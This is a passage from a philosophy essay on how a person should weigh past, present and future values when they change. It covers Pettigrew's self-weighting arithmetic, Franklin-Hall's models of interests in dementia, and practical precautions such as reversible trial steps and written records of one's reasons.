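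For example, suppose a woman rates remaining childless at 6, always has, and would continue to do so if she didn't adopt. Her past self rated adopting at 2 and her present self rates it at 4, but if she adopted she would come to rate it at 9. If she gives her past, present and future selves weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, the value of adopting is

(0.2 × 2) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 9) = 5.1,

so she should remain childless. With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, it is

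(0.1 × 2) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.6 × 9) = 6.8,

so she should adopt. Pettigrew says that his principles do not determine the weights exactly, so both choices might be rational.

The ratings must also mean the same thing for each self. Conversion can make people care more intensely. If the future mother rated adoption at 30, adoption would win even if she had only 20% of the weight and the present self had 60%. A sect that made its members fervent enough would gain the same advantage.

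Some philosophers deny that future selves automatically have a claim on the present one. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. He doesn't think this would be wrong, but he sees no attraction in it now and doubts that he must start working towards it. The fact that the future desires will be his isn't enough to give him a reason now, since his birthday in ten years will also be his and he has no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer still thinks people sometimes have good reason to let future concerns count in the present.

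Parfit's objection to giving one's own selves special treatment also applies to Pettigrew's method if the aim is to find out which values are right. Pettigrew can reply that he bases his weights on the duties people have to their other selves, and that he isn't trying to identify the wisest self. But then a corrupted self has as good a claim as an improved one, since both have to live with the result. A slave-ship captain could weigh all his selves without considering the captives, unless he also recognised duties to other people.

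Dementia is a different case, because people with it may lose a value without ever deciding against it. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes Ms Bell, who used to think it important to keep certain heirlooms in the family but now, with advanced dementia, enjoys giving them to neighbours. Does her old wish still affect what is good for her?

On what Franklin-Hall calls the Presentist Model, a person's earlier attitudes have no bearing on her present interests, because only her present attitudes do. On the Status Model, her present outlook has sole authority over her values until she can no longer form attitudes of the right kind, after which her former values have authority. Supporters of this model disagree about which attitudes are the right kind. Ronald Dworkin thinks she must be able to form a view of her life as a whole, whereas Agnieszka Jaworska, in her later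 work, thinks she need only be able to care about something.

Franklin-Hall defends the Revision Model, which holds that a person's later values normally replace her earlier ones because she has revised them, and that taking her seriously means accepting how she has made up her mind. But if dementia has left her unable to understand and appreciate why she held a value, she has not revised it, so it still counts towards her interests, along with whatever she cares about now. The table applies the models to Ms Bell at 85, when she still cares about pleasing others, and at 88, when she has lost the ability to care in Jaworska's sense.

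| Model | Does her old wish count at 85? | Does it count at 88? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentist | No | No |
| Status, Jaworska's version | No | Yes |
| Status, Dworkin's version | Yes, in place of her present values | Yes |
| Revision | Yes, alongside her present concerns | Yes |

Franklin-Hall finds it strange that on Jaworska's version the old wish would stop mattering and then matter again three years later. Where old and new concerns conflict, he suggests asking what Ms Bell, as she was before her illness, would want if she were watching her present life with sympathy and knew that she was about to take her present self's place. A critic might object that people with dementia want others to take their present outlook seriously, not to look after the values and projects they used to have. Franklin-Hall replies that on his model their present outlook matters too.

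For people without such an impairment, the Revision Model gives authority to the later agent, but not because she is more likely to be right. Franklin-Hall thinks her present values should guide what others do for her sake even when an observer has good evidence that her judgement has got worse, provided she can understand what she gave up and answer for the change. This applies even if she let her old ideals fade without thinking about them.

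The middle-aged nobleman seems to meet this condition, so the model implies that keeping the estate may now be in his interest. It doesn't follow that his wife should let him keep it, because the model only covers what is good for him. Even when we are judging what is good for a person, their past values do not always count. Franklin-Hall imagines Friedrich, who despised the elderly and thought his own simple concerns should be ignored once he was old. We might reasonably disregard this value even if he lost it through dementia rather than reflection.

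### What an agent can do without knowing

An agent that can't tell progress from corruption still has to act, and it can try to change in reversible steps. The woman considering the religious community might go for three months, keep her flat and her job, and spend one weekend in four with old friends. This limits the damage if the community is bad for her, but she may never learn what its members value unless she commits fully. Some changes, such as becoming a parent, can't be tried this way.

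Small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose she reviews her values every month and accepts any change that keeps at least 95% of the previous month's values. After twenty reviews she might have kept only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of her original values, even though each change met her standard. She should therefore compare her current values with those she had when she first arrived, as well as with last month's.

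She can do that more easily if she writes down her present reasons before she goes. A useful record would include what she values and why, what evidence would change her mind, and which influences she would distrust. If she writes that she would distrust a change that came after weeks without sleep, she can later check whether hers did. The record would also protect her from remembering her old views as sillier than they were. But it contains only what she understood at the time, and she may find it hard to abandon a view she has defended at length on paper.

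She could also ask a friend outside the community to hold her savings for a year and return them only after hearing her reasons. Unlike the nobleman's promise, this arrangement delays her later self but still lets her explain herself. But a patient fanatic can wait a year, and someone who has changed for the better is delayed needlessly. The friend also gains power over her and has values of his own, which may change too.

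All these precautions take time, and other people may be harmed during the delay. If Newton had begun to doubt the slave trade in 1750, he could have called for several years of careful reflection and made his voyages in the meantime. Such caution about his values would have been reckless toward the captives. If he had stayed in port and his doubts had proved groundless, he could have sailed the following year. But he could not have undone the deaths on a voyage or been sure of finding and freeing the people he had sold. An agent that wants to keep its options open should therefore ask which of its actions it could reverse, and it may have to stop doing something before it has decided whether its old values were wrong.
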